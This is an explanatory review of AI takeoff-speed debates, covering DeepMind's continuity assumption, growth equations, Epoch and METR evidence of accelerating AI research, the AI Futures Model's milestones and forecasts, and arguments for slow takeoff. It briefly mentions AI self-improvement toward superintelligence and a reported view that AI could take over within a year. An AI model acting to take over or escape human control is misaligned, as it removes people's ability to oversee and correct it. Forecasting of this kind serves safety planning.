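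These two expectations are compatible because one is about progress over calendar time and the other is about progress relative to research effort. Suppose a laboratory did as much research in one week of 2030 as in all of 2025. A graph of its progress over time would rise very steeply that week. If the horizontal axis showed research effort instead, the week would be as wide as all of 2025, and the slope could be the same in both periods.

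Shah and colleagues need the assumption because they want to test their safety methods on each generation of AI and fix what goes wrong before the next. If AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human labour obsolete, they would very likely have missed some major problem. If capabilities instead improve smoothly as inputs grow, they can plan for what the next few increases in scale might bring and leave planning for more powerful systems until later. A developer also chooses its own inputs, so it has much more warning than outsiders who see only release dates, and it can prepare before a larger training run or pause after one.

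Shah and colleagues' approach can tolerate a sudden improvement if it is not too large, too frequent or too general. An improvement is too large if it takes a model from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. The harms that concern them most involve complex plans, which need reliability. For example, if a model suddenly becomes able to do each step of a twenty-step plan 70 percent of the time, it will complete the plan about once in 1,250 attempts. At 99 percent per step, it will succeed about four times in five.

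Surprises are too frequent if developers can't deal with them all at reasonable expense. They are too general if many abilities leap at once, because when only one skill leaps, the model's other weaknesses still limit it. The paper gives no figures for "frequent" or "reasonable", so people could apply these tests to the same record and disagree.

A footnote adds that a sufficiently drastic acceleration in capabilities, relative to computation, data and research effort, would count as a jump even if the curve had no break. If capabilities rise faster only because researchers are putting in more effort, approximate continuity still holds.

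Shah and colleagues see a significant chance that AI able to do machine-learning research as well as an expert would cause a large jump in AI capabilities relative to time. They don't count this as an exception to their assumption, because a rapid increase in research effort, most of it from AI, would cause the jump.

### Steady by effort, explosive by the calendar

A growth equation that Shah and colleagues take from economics shows how this could work:

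(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*

*A* is the efficiency of AI software, which can stand in for capability here, and *I* is the amount of research effort at a given moment. The left side is the proportional growth rate of *A*. On the right, *θ* sets the overall pace, *β* is how quickly improvements get harder to find, and *λ* is how much progress speeds up when effort increases. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips *c*, then effort is proportional to capability, so *I* = *cA*.

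In the simplest case, *β* is 0 and *λ* is 1, so improvements never get harder and twice the effort produces twice the progress. The equation becomes

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θI*.

Each unit of effort now raises the logarithm of capability by the same amount, *θ*. Capability therefore doubles with every (ln 2)/*θ* units of effort, and a plot of its logarithm against total effort is a straight line.

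To see what happens over time, replace *I* with *cA*. This gives d*A*/d*t* = *θcA*², which has the solution

1/*A* = 1/*A*₀ − *θct*,

where *A*₀ is capability at the start. When capability doubles from *A* to 2*A*, the left side falls by 1/(2*A*), which takes a time of 1/(2*θcA*). An AI that is twice as capable therefore takes half as long to double again. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones go as follows.

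| Capability | Research effort (first doubling = 1) | Months taken | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 to 4 | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 to 8 | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| 8 to 16 | 1 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| 16 to 32 | 1 | 0.75 | 23.25 |

The series 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 24 months, so every further doubling happens within two years of the start. Real capability can't become infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then. Until it does, progress is explosive when plotted against calendar time, even though it stays exactly on trend when plotted against effort.

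This is an illustration, not an estimate. Improvements normally get harder to find, so *β* is greater than 0. Each doubling then takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if *λ*/*β*, which economists call the returns to research, is greater than 1. The next table keeps *λ* at 1 and the first doubling at 12 months.

| *β* | Returns to research (*λ*/*β*) | First four doublings, in months | Time for all doublings |
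|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.4 years |
| 0.83 | 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | about 9 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 | no limit |

None of these worlds contains a jump relative to effort, but the timing of progress differs greatly between them. The returns of 1.2 come from an estimate for AI software that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite. The figure of 0.83 is for computer chess, which has the best data. Shah and colleagues report it from work by Erdil and others, with a standard error of 0.15, so returns slightly above 1 are possible even for chess. The median estimates for four other fields, including computer vision, are above 1, but the differences from 1 are not statistically significant.

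The equation overstates the speed of progress by leaving out the experiments that research needs, and understates it by assuming that nobody adds more chips. Shah and colleagues conclude only that accelerating growth is plausible. They call the accelerating case "foom", but their use of the word, unlike Yudkowsky's, doesn't depend on how many projects are involved.

The result also depends on whose effort is counted. In the first table, the stock of chips never changes, and the number of human researchers needn't change either. A graph of capability against either one would be as explosive as the graph against time. The line is straight only if effort includes the work AI does, and if an hour of work from an AI that is twice as efficient counts as two hours. This could make approximate continuity true by definition, because any surprising gain could be attributed to extra effort by AI. Testing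 the assumption requires measuring effort separately from progress.

Even if approximate continuity holds, progress may be too fast for people to keep up. Suppose a laboratory builds a new model at each doubling and its staff need three months to test one. On the first table's schedule, they can keep up through the third doubling but not the fourth. Shah and colleagues answer that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work on safety. Testing would then speed up along with research, provided AI is as good at finding problems as it is at improving AI, and people can check its conclusions quickly. Shah and colleagues expect the transition to be a time of elevated risk.

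### Years of past progress

Older definitions of continuity measure progress against calendar time. Katja Grace measures a jump by how many years of progress at the past rate it equals. Matthew Barnett, who compiled *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, inverted her idea to define a "continuous takeoff" as one in which powerful AI develops roughly as people would have expected by extrapolating from the past. He took the term from a newsletter by Rohin Shah, later the first author of DeepMind's paper.

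The takeoff in the first table is perfectly smooth by DeepMind's definition but not continuous by Barnett's. A forecaster who saw capability double in the first year might expect it to keep doubling every year and reach 4 at month 24. Capability actually reaches 32 before then, which is five years of progress at the old rate in less than two years.

Grace's measure gives a third answer if each doubling comes from a separate model. Each model is then a modest step, equal to one year of past progress, and only the short time between models is surprising. If the laboratory kept its work secret until month 23 and then released only its latest model, the same research would look like a jump of several years.

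Barnett's definition also depends on which past trend a forecaster extrapolates. The Industrial Revolution was discontinuous relative to the trend of the eighteenth century. But Robin Hanson sees economic history as a series of growth modes, each faster than the last, so on his view another acceleration would continue the pattern. The same problem arises when forecasters plot progress against inputs, because a trend that is linear from one unit of effort to ten may not stay linear up to a thousand.

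### How rare are jumps?

DeepMind's case for approximate continuity starts with how large research fields work. Thousands of people and billions of dollars go into improving AI, and the work is split into many smaller problems. Some depend on one another, so if researchers suddenly solve one, the unsolved ones still limit overall progress. Others are alternative routes to the same improvement, so progress is the sum of many contributions, and an unusual success in one adds little to the total. Researchers also tend to take the easiest large gains first.

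The historical evidence comes from a search by Grace and others for extremely rapid progress on things people were trying to improve. They found several jumps equal to more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. Shah and colleagues conclude that such jumps are rare, because it took an extensive search to find them.

Grace's search measured jumps against calendar time, whereas DeepMind assumes that progress is smooth relative to inputs. This difference probably makes DeepMind's assumption more plausible, because some historical jumps may have come from sudden rises in spending, which is how Christiano explained AlphaGo. Those jumps would shrink or disappear if progress were plotted against inputs. But the technologies in the search depended on human researchers, whose numbers don't double in a few months, so the record is little guide to how often jumps occur when the research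 workforce itself is improving rapidly.

Shah and colleagues agree with Yudkowsky that AI improving AI could cause drastic acceleration over time, but they don't expect it to cause jumps relative to inputs. They allow for exceptions. A completely different approach to building AI could progress at its own rate, which would require them to rethink their plan. A new training method could also suddenly outperform existing ones, the way the transformer, the design behind today's language models, outperformed older designs as models grew. They think this is unlikely but don't rule it out.

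Measurements of AI itself look smoother when they combine many tasks. Shah and colleagues cite three results from 2024:

- Gadre and others predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation that the model itself needed.
- Ruan and others found that one underlying factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly across a 100,000-fold range of computation.
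- Owen found that scores on two broad collections of tests were predictable when computation rose tenfold, but with errors of up to 20 percentage points.

A 20-point error could be the difference between a model that is usually wrong and one that is usually right, so a developer who relies on broad scores can still be poorly prepared.

Performance on single tasks is even less predictable. In 2022, Wei and others described "emergent abilities", which large models have but small ones lack, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' scores. In 2023, Schaeffer and others argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten words long and a model gets credit only if every word is correct. If its accuracy on each word rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, its chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1 to 11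 to 60 percent. The model gets steadily better at choosing words, but it appears to acquire the ability suddenly.

Sparse data added to the effect. Some graphs had only five models spread over a huge range of sizes, so a gradual rise could look like a sudden jump. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which accuracy went from guessing to more than 90 percent between one model and the next larger one. In the two they describe, the larger model used roughly ten times as much computation or more.

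This debate didn't fully vindicate DeepMind's assumption, as Shah and colleagues admit. The smoother scores give credit for each correct word, but users care whether the whole answer is right. Researchers may also have chosen those scores only after they saw the sudden gains, which is close to Yudkowsky's point that some measure of progress is always smooth. Most of the studies varied only model size, but better prompts, tools or additional training can also improve an existing model cheaply. If outsiders discovered such a method for a model already on sale, many people could gain new abilities at once, before anyone had tested those abilities for safety.

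### A five-point step and a doubled speed

The distinction between jumps and speed applies to benchmark results from late 2026. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, the kind of broad measure on which Shah and colleagues expect smooth progress. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year.

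At that rate, five points take 5/14 of a year, or a little over four months. The step could be a discontinuity of at most that size, because the trend would have produced some of the gain anyway in the time between the two models. That is much smaller than the hundred-year jumps in Grace's search.

How many months of progress five points represent depends on the baseline rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress was two to three times as fast among "reasoning" models as among ordinary language models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they became common from late 2024. The rate of 14 points a year covers the period since September 2024, so it mostly reflects progress since reasoning models became common. If the earlier rate was a half or a third of that, five points would represent about nine to thirteen months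 of progress at the earlier rate.

The scores are also uncertain. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 164. Fable 5.1 was at 166 by 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6 Astra was at 169 by November. Epoch AI presumably revised the scores as more test results came in. GPT-6 Astra's three-point revision is more than half as large as the step to Fable 5.2.

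A single score also hides differences between skills. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but was behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Individual skills can also change very quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. That improvement was large but narrow, and it did not come in one step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the index.

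The evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for a jump. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computation and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

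Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Most of the evidence also comes from well-specified tasks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

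A year of doubled progress could contain a jump. Suppose an index that used to rise by 14 points a year rises by 28. If the pace has doubled and stays there, the index will rise by 28 points again the next year. If one breakthrough added 14 points once and the underlying pace hasn't changed, it will rise by 14. If the pace is still accelerating, as in the first table, it will rise by more than 28.

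In three of the four measures that Epoch AI studied, the arrival of reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a faster trend. The fourth, a set of unusual programming problems that allowed only five attempts, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later scores. A separate straight line for each type of model did best on the three measures that accelerated, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

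Some forecasters expect the latest acceleration to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is compatible with that forecast but falls well short of evidence for it. Measurement may not settle the matter quickly, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

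DeepMind's assumption needs a different test because it is about progress relative to inputs. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic, so progress there has sped up relative to computation alone. But it may still be on trend relative to computation and research effort together, since METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, which adds to research effort.

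Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra effort that would take. Capability grows through both more computation and better software, so if computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of growth. If software used to supply half of the growth, it must improve three times as fast, and if it supplied two thirds, 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

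Software research needs both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the pace of research rises with the square root of labour. Making software progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because researchers who move faster also use up the easy improvements faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelve times.

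On these figures, about ten times the labour has produced only two to three times the software progress at Anthropic, so progress hasn't jumped relative to effort. But Cotra inferred the labour from the progress by assuming a smooth relationship between them, so her estimate isn't evidence that the relationship is smooth. The staff's figure is separate evidence, though people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

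An independent test would compare capability with records of how much research people and AI did. METR saw internal data of this kind, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled whether progress was smooth relative to effort.

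## The AI Futures Model: one forecast, several takeoffs

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to predict both the date of advanced AI and the speed of takeoff with a single model. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) simulates research at a leading AI company many times under different assumptions and records when AI reaches each of five milestones. Each simulation therefore produces five dates that could count as the arrival of advanced AI, and ten intervals between pairs of milestones that could count as the takeoff.

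From weakest to strongest, the milestones are:

- Automated Coder: AI that can do all of the company's coding and replace everyone who writes code there.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: AI that can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs human researchers.
- Superintelligent AI Researcher: AI that is above the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person is above the median researcher.
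- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI: AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Superintelligence: AI that is above the best humans by twice as much as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The group measures these gaps in standard deviations. If the best researcher is one in a thousand, that person is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and a Superintelligent AI Researcher would be about 9.3 above it. The definitions also compare AI with a present-day company, so the standard stays fixed while real companies speed up. For example, an Automated Coder using 5 percent of that company's computing power must be as productive as all the company's human coders would be without AI.

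The simulations mainly model AI research. TED-AI and superintelligence also cover law, medicine and all other fields, so the group makes only very rough estimates of their dates from the simulations.

### What sets the speed of each stage

The model's first stage lasts until the Automated Coder arrives. The December version estimated that date by extrapolating METR's measurements of AI's "time horizon", the length of coding task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete at a given success rate. It then adjusted the date for three factors. Slower growth in computing power and staff would delay it, while AI's own help with research would bring it forward. The time horizon may also double faster and faster, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which doubling at a constant rate would never reach.

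The parameter behind the last adjustment can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, as Thomas Kwa points out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026).

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. At this point AI still lacks "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The stage is shorter if automated coding speeds up research a lot, which it won't if a shortage of computing power holds up experiments. It is also shorter if AI's taste improves quickly, or was already good when coding became fully automated. An AI with excellent taste that was held back only by its coding would pass through this stage almost at once.

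In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but new ideas also get harder to find. To see which effect is stronger, the group asks how long each doubling of AI's boost to software research would take if only taste improved. With Lifland's median assumptions, each doubling takes

2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

times as long as the one before. The fraction compares how quickly ideas get harder to find with how quickly better taste compensates. If the first doubling took six months, the next two would take 7.2 and 8.6 months. In *AI 2027*, the scenario the same group published in April 2025, each doubling took only about 0.7 times as long as the last, which gives 6, 4.2 and 2.9 months.

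Lifland's assumptions are very uncertain, so the simulations vary widely. Doublings get faster in 38 percent of them, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. Takeoffs in the model are faster than these figures suggest because the company also keeps adding computers. Some takeoffs go from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months, while others stall until more computing power is available.

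### Moving the start of the clock

With Lifland's assumptions, the model gave a 26 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 43 percent chance within three years. His own forecasts in December 2025 were 30 and 60 percent.

Lifland raised the three-year figure by more because the model leaves out what AI could do for chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Those changes take longer than software improvements, but they could still lead to superintelligence within three years if better research taste wasn't enough. He also thought a company with vast amounts of AI labour would choose research that needs fewer experiments. His median date for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, fairly late by the group's standards, but he expected superintelligence to follow fairly soon after.

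These percentages depend on which milestone we start counting from. Suppose the Automated Coder arrives in January 2030, the Superhuman AI Researcher in January 2031, TED-AI in July 2031 and superintelligence in January 2032.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Takeoff lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | superintelligence | 24 months |
| Automated Coder | TED-AI | 18 months |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | superintelligence | 12 months |
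| Superhuman AI Researcher | TED-AI | 6 months |

Forecasters use all four of these intervals. Lifland's percentages are for the first. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August 2026, adjusts the second. METR defines takeoff by the third, but later in the same note describes a "second phase of takeoff" that starts at the Automated Coder. Karthik Tadepalli's objection to the group's latest forecast is about the fourth.

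Measuring takeoff from the Superhuman AI Researcher leaves the second stage out of every simulated takeoff, so it can only make takeoff look faster. Lifland's 30 percent is therefore a minimum for the chance that superintelligence follows the Superhuman AI Researcher within a year. How much higher that chance is depends on the length of the second stage. Suppose there are ten equally likely futures, and three of them go from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year. Another three take eighteen months, including eight months in the second stage. Measured from the later start, those three take only ten months, so the chance of a takeoff in under a year rises from 30 to 60 percent.

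### Early coding automation and fast takeoff

The AI Futures Project reports a link between early coding automation and fast takeoff. Its evidence is based on the "superhuman coder", a stricter milestone from *AI 2027* that requires AI coders to be much faster and more numerous than human coders. Among simulations that reach this milestone in 2027, 35 percent have doublings that speed up more sharply than in *AI 2027*, about twice the share in all simulations.

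The group gives two causes for the link. First, under some assumptions, automation is more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. If research depended less on scarce computers, for example, AI labour would bring that milestone forward and speed up the progress after it. Second, the group built in a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly its research taste improves. Because that part of the link is assumed, the simulations can't confirm it.

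As with Ward's easy and hard worlds, selecting the early cases changes the mix of worlds. An early superhuman coder is a sign that automation is powerful, but that doesn't mean a company would get a faster takeoff by spending more money to reach the same milestone a year sooner.

Kokotajlo wasn't sure the link was right. Part of him thought a later takeoff should be extremely fast, because of the spare-hardware argument that also counts against Forethought's view. The first methods to cross the important thresholds would probably also waste computing power, leaving a lot of room for quick efficiency gains. He trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, and thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than the value of any one assumption.

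Another of the group's methods always pairs a later takeoff with a slower one, because it stretches the wait before takeoff and the takeoff itself by the same factor. *AI 2027* depicts a takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence over the course of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They calculated that if progress continued at that pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July the estimated pace had risen to about 75 percent, which would stretch the scenario's twelve-month takeoff to sixteen months.

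### A year of updates

During 2026 the group's dates moved a long way, but its takeoffs didn't always move with them.

| Update | Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median date | Effect on takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early or mid-2032 | |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | little change |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | simulated takeoffs somewhat slower |

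The April changes in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) came mostly from faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo changed his estimate of how often AI's time horizon doubles from every five and a half months to every four. Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

The group's median dates for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier, roughly as much as Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder. The similar shifts suggest that he expected the same takeoff to start sooner, although the gap between two median dates isn't exactly the median time between the milestones. He did adjust some takeoff assumptions, which made the takeoff in his forecast slightly faster.

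*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a second way to date the Automated Coder, based on how much AI speeds up coding. It assumes that the extra speed, meaning the speedup minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo used his estimate of 2 for the current speedup, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Extrapolations from time horizons and from company revenue gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident.

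The forecast dates got earlier in the same update that made takeoff slower in the model, but neither change caused the other. Earlier versions had let a company benefit from a new algorithm without first training an AI that used it. Once the AI Futures Project simulated those training runs, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

The group also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI advances as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Before August, its documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none.

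Halstead adjusted the model's takeoffs by hand. He set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and TED-AI in a random quarter of the simulations, in case real research has delays that are not in the model. Because the model leaves out automated chip research and production, he also capped this period at two, five or ten years in most simulations.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for the Automated Coder have stayed about two years apart throughout these updates. They also disagree about what happens afterwards, mainly because they expect research taste to improve at different rates, according to an author's reply from the AI Futures Project. In August, Kokotajlo's median for this rate was 3 and Lifland's was 2.3.

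### The November forecast

METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecast dates again. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

Their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 also implies an Automated Coder by then, because a Superhuman AI Researcher must meet the requirements for an Automated Coder. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder must therefore have shifted at least two years earlier since August.

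One of the forecasters' new estimates uses the link between early automation and fast takeoff. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 times in May made the median later, because it ruled out many of the futures with the steepest growth.

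The February 2027 date deserves little weight by itself. It comes from a small, extreme subset of the model's futures, and the model had just been badly wrong for reasons Lifland and colleagues couldn't firmly establish. They also used simpler methods, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Tadepalli thinks extra computing power for experiments probably drove some of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the speedup from AI labour was less than 1.7 times, and the filter selected futures with too much automation.

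The group's 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028 is also a forecast of a short takeoff. The Superhuman AI Researcher is very unlikely to arrive before 2027, so if TED-AI arrives before 2028, it will almost certainly be within about a year of the Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland's 30 percent from December 2025 was also for a takeoff of less than a year, but the two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because his takeoff started at the weaker Automated Coder and ended at superintelligence, which is much more demanding than TED-AI.

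"Superintelligence in 2027" also has several meanings. Tadepalli uses "superintelligence" for TED-AI, which only has to match the top experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, applies the word even to the Superhuman AI Researcher, and puts the chance of that milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. The AI Futures Project uses it only for AI far above the best humans. The same person could therefore consistently give "superintelligence in 2027" a chance of almost half in Mowshowitz's sense and a very low chance in the AI Futures Project's sense.

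Mowshowitz also reports that Paul Christiano, who in 2021 doubted that AI would arrive within ten years, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

A variant of the model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) shows how much the step to TED-AI depends on a single assumption. It divides research taste into two skills. One is finding small experiments whose results hold at large scale, which AI can practise because the feedback is clear. The other is judging whether a better score reflects anything valuable, which is much harder to check.

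If both skills improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation, TED-AI arrives in February 2029. Nobody has measured the slower rate well, so the variant doesn't show that 2029 is the better forecast. But it does show how much Tadepalli's objection could matter. Slower improvement in the second skill alone delays TED-AI by twenty months, and rapid progress on well-specified tasks reveals little about that skill.

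### A timelines model with a takeoff inside it

Kwa's model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It doesn't use time horizons or treat research taste as a separate skill. The pace at which software improves is

d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*).

*S* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so at 99 percent automation each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour. The exponent *α* reduces the benefit of this extra labour. If *α* is 0.25, which is within Kwa's range, 100 times the labour makes research only about three times as fast. The other exponents determine how much computing power helps and how quickly software improvements get harder to find.

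As effective compute grows, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. Depending on how steep the curve is, going from 50 to 73 percent takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute, and going from 50 to 99 percent takes about a thousand to 240 million times as much. The median simulation passes 99 percent in 2032.

METR describes this as a forecast of timelines, not takeoff, because it leaves out the extra acceleration that could come from superhuman research taste. But Kwa assumes that AI could already do 25 to 50 percent of AI research tasks in January 2026, so the forecast implies that reaching 99 percent will take six or seven years from then. Davidson's definition of takeoff begins at 20 percent of tasks, so it covers most of that period. Davidson could therefore read Kwa's timeline as a slow takeoff in AI research, while Kwa would say takeoff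 hadn't started.

The two models' forecasts also conflict. By Kwa's account, the AI Futures Model's faster scenarios reach superintelligence by about mid-2031, a year or so before his median simulation automates 99 percent of AI research. Different milestones can't explain this, because superintelligence should come after nearly full automation. Kwa deliberately made conservative assumptions, including that AI never automates everything. He still suspects that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down.

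### Smooth thinking, sudden technology

The AI Futures Project and METR both measure what AI can do. In her essay *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra prefers to measure what happens to physical technology. The essay refers to the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so it dates from after April 2025, when the group published its first one.

Cotra imagines a world where AI can do all the intellectual work of science by mid-2028, and asks how much progress fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year, measured in years at the old human pace.

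On the "fast takeoff" view, AI spends months improving its own software until it is unfathomably superhuman, while physical technology barely speeds up. Then, within months, weeks or days, the AI develops technologies that would have taken people centuries. In a footnote, Cotra explains that AI's cognitive abilities in this scenario would rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029, as in the AI Futures Project's model.

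Suppose physical technology makes one year of progress in 2028 and 200 years of progress in the first three months of 2029. Its pace would have jumped from 1 to 800 years of progress per calendar year, even though AI's abilities may have followed a smooth curve throughout. Someone at the AI company would have watched a takeoff that lasted a year or more, while an engineer at a battery factory would have seen one that lasted three months and came almost without warning.

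On the "slow takeoff" view, AI has to automate the physical work of making chips and the machines that produce them, as well as software, to start the feedback loop. Takeoff then lasts years, and people outside AI companies see physical technology advance faster before AI can do all of science.

Cotra thinks a slower takeoff would probably also start later, as in the AI Futures Model. She adds that a later start would leave room for more acceleration before science is fully automated. Measuring takeoff only from full automation would leave out that earlier acceleration.

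Loose definitions of AGI can produce the opposite pattern. Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder version in mind, so they exaggerate how long takeoff from AGI will last. With the invented dates above, someone who called the Automated Coder "AGI" would expect AGI in January 2030 and superintelligence two years later. Someone who saved the term for TED-AI would expect AGI in July 2031 and superintelligence six months later. Both expect the same events on the same dates, but the first person appears to predict an earlier AGI and a slower takeoff.

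## Attempts to replace the words, and what "slowing down" means in policy

AI companies have used the language of takeoff to explain their plans as well as their forecasts. An early example is OpenAI's February 2023 strategy statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI preferred a gradual transition to a sudden one because people and governments would have time to adapt. It also compared early and late AGI, each with a slow or a fast takeoff. Many people at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". Readers debated this passage on the online forum LessWrong, in a discussion titled *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*.

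OpenAI was referring to the takeoff from the first AGI to its more powerful successors. It thought the safest future was one where AGI came early and much stronger systems took a long time to follow. It didn't specify how long, and it expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition started slowly.

### The case for an early start

In June 2023, two people with no contact with OpenAI's leadership tried to write down the strongest version of this argument, which neither of them fully accepted. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* has four steps:

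1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one, because safety work and regulation can keep up and each generation of AI can help to make the next one safe.
2. Takeoff is more likely to be slow and continuous if AGI comes early.
3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments can respond to something they have seen.
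4. People can get through an early AGI and a slow takeoff safely.

The two writers concede that a late AGI with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, because people would have more time before takeoff and just as much during it. They argue for an early AGI only because they doubt that a slow takeoff will still be possible later. In 2023 a handful of Western companies led the field, and most of them took the risks seriously. Later there might be more companies, some in China and some less cautious, so an agreement to slow down would be harder to reach. Spare computing hardware might also build up and make takeoff more abrupt.

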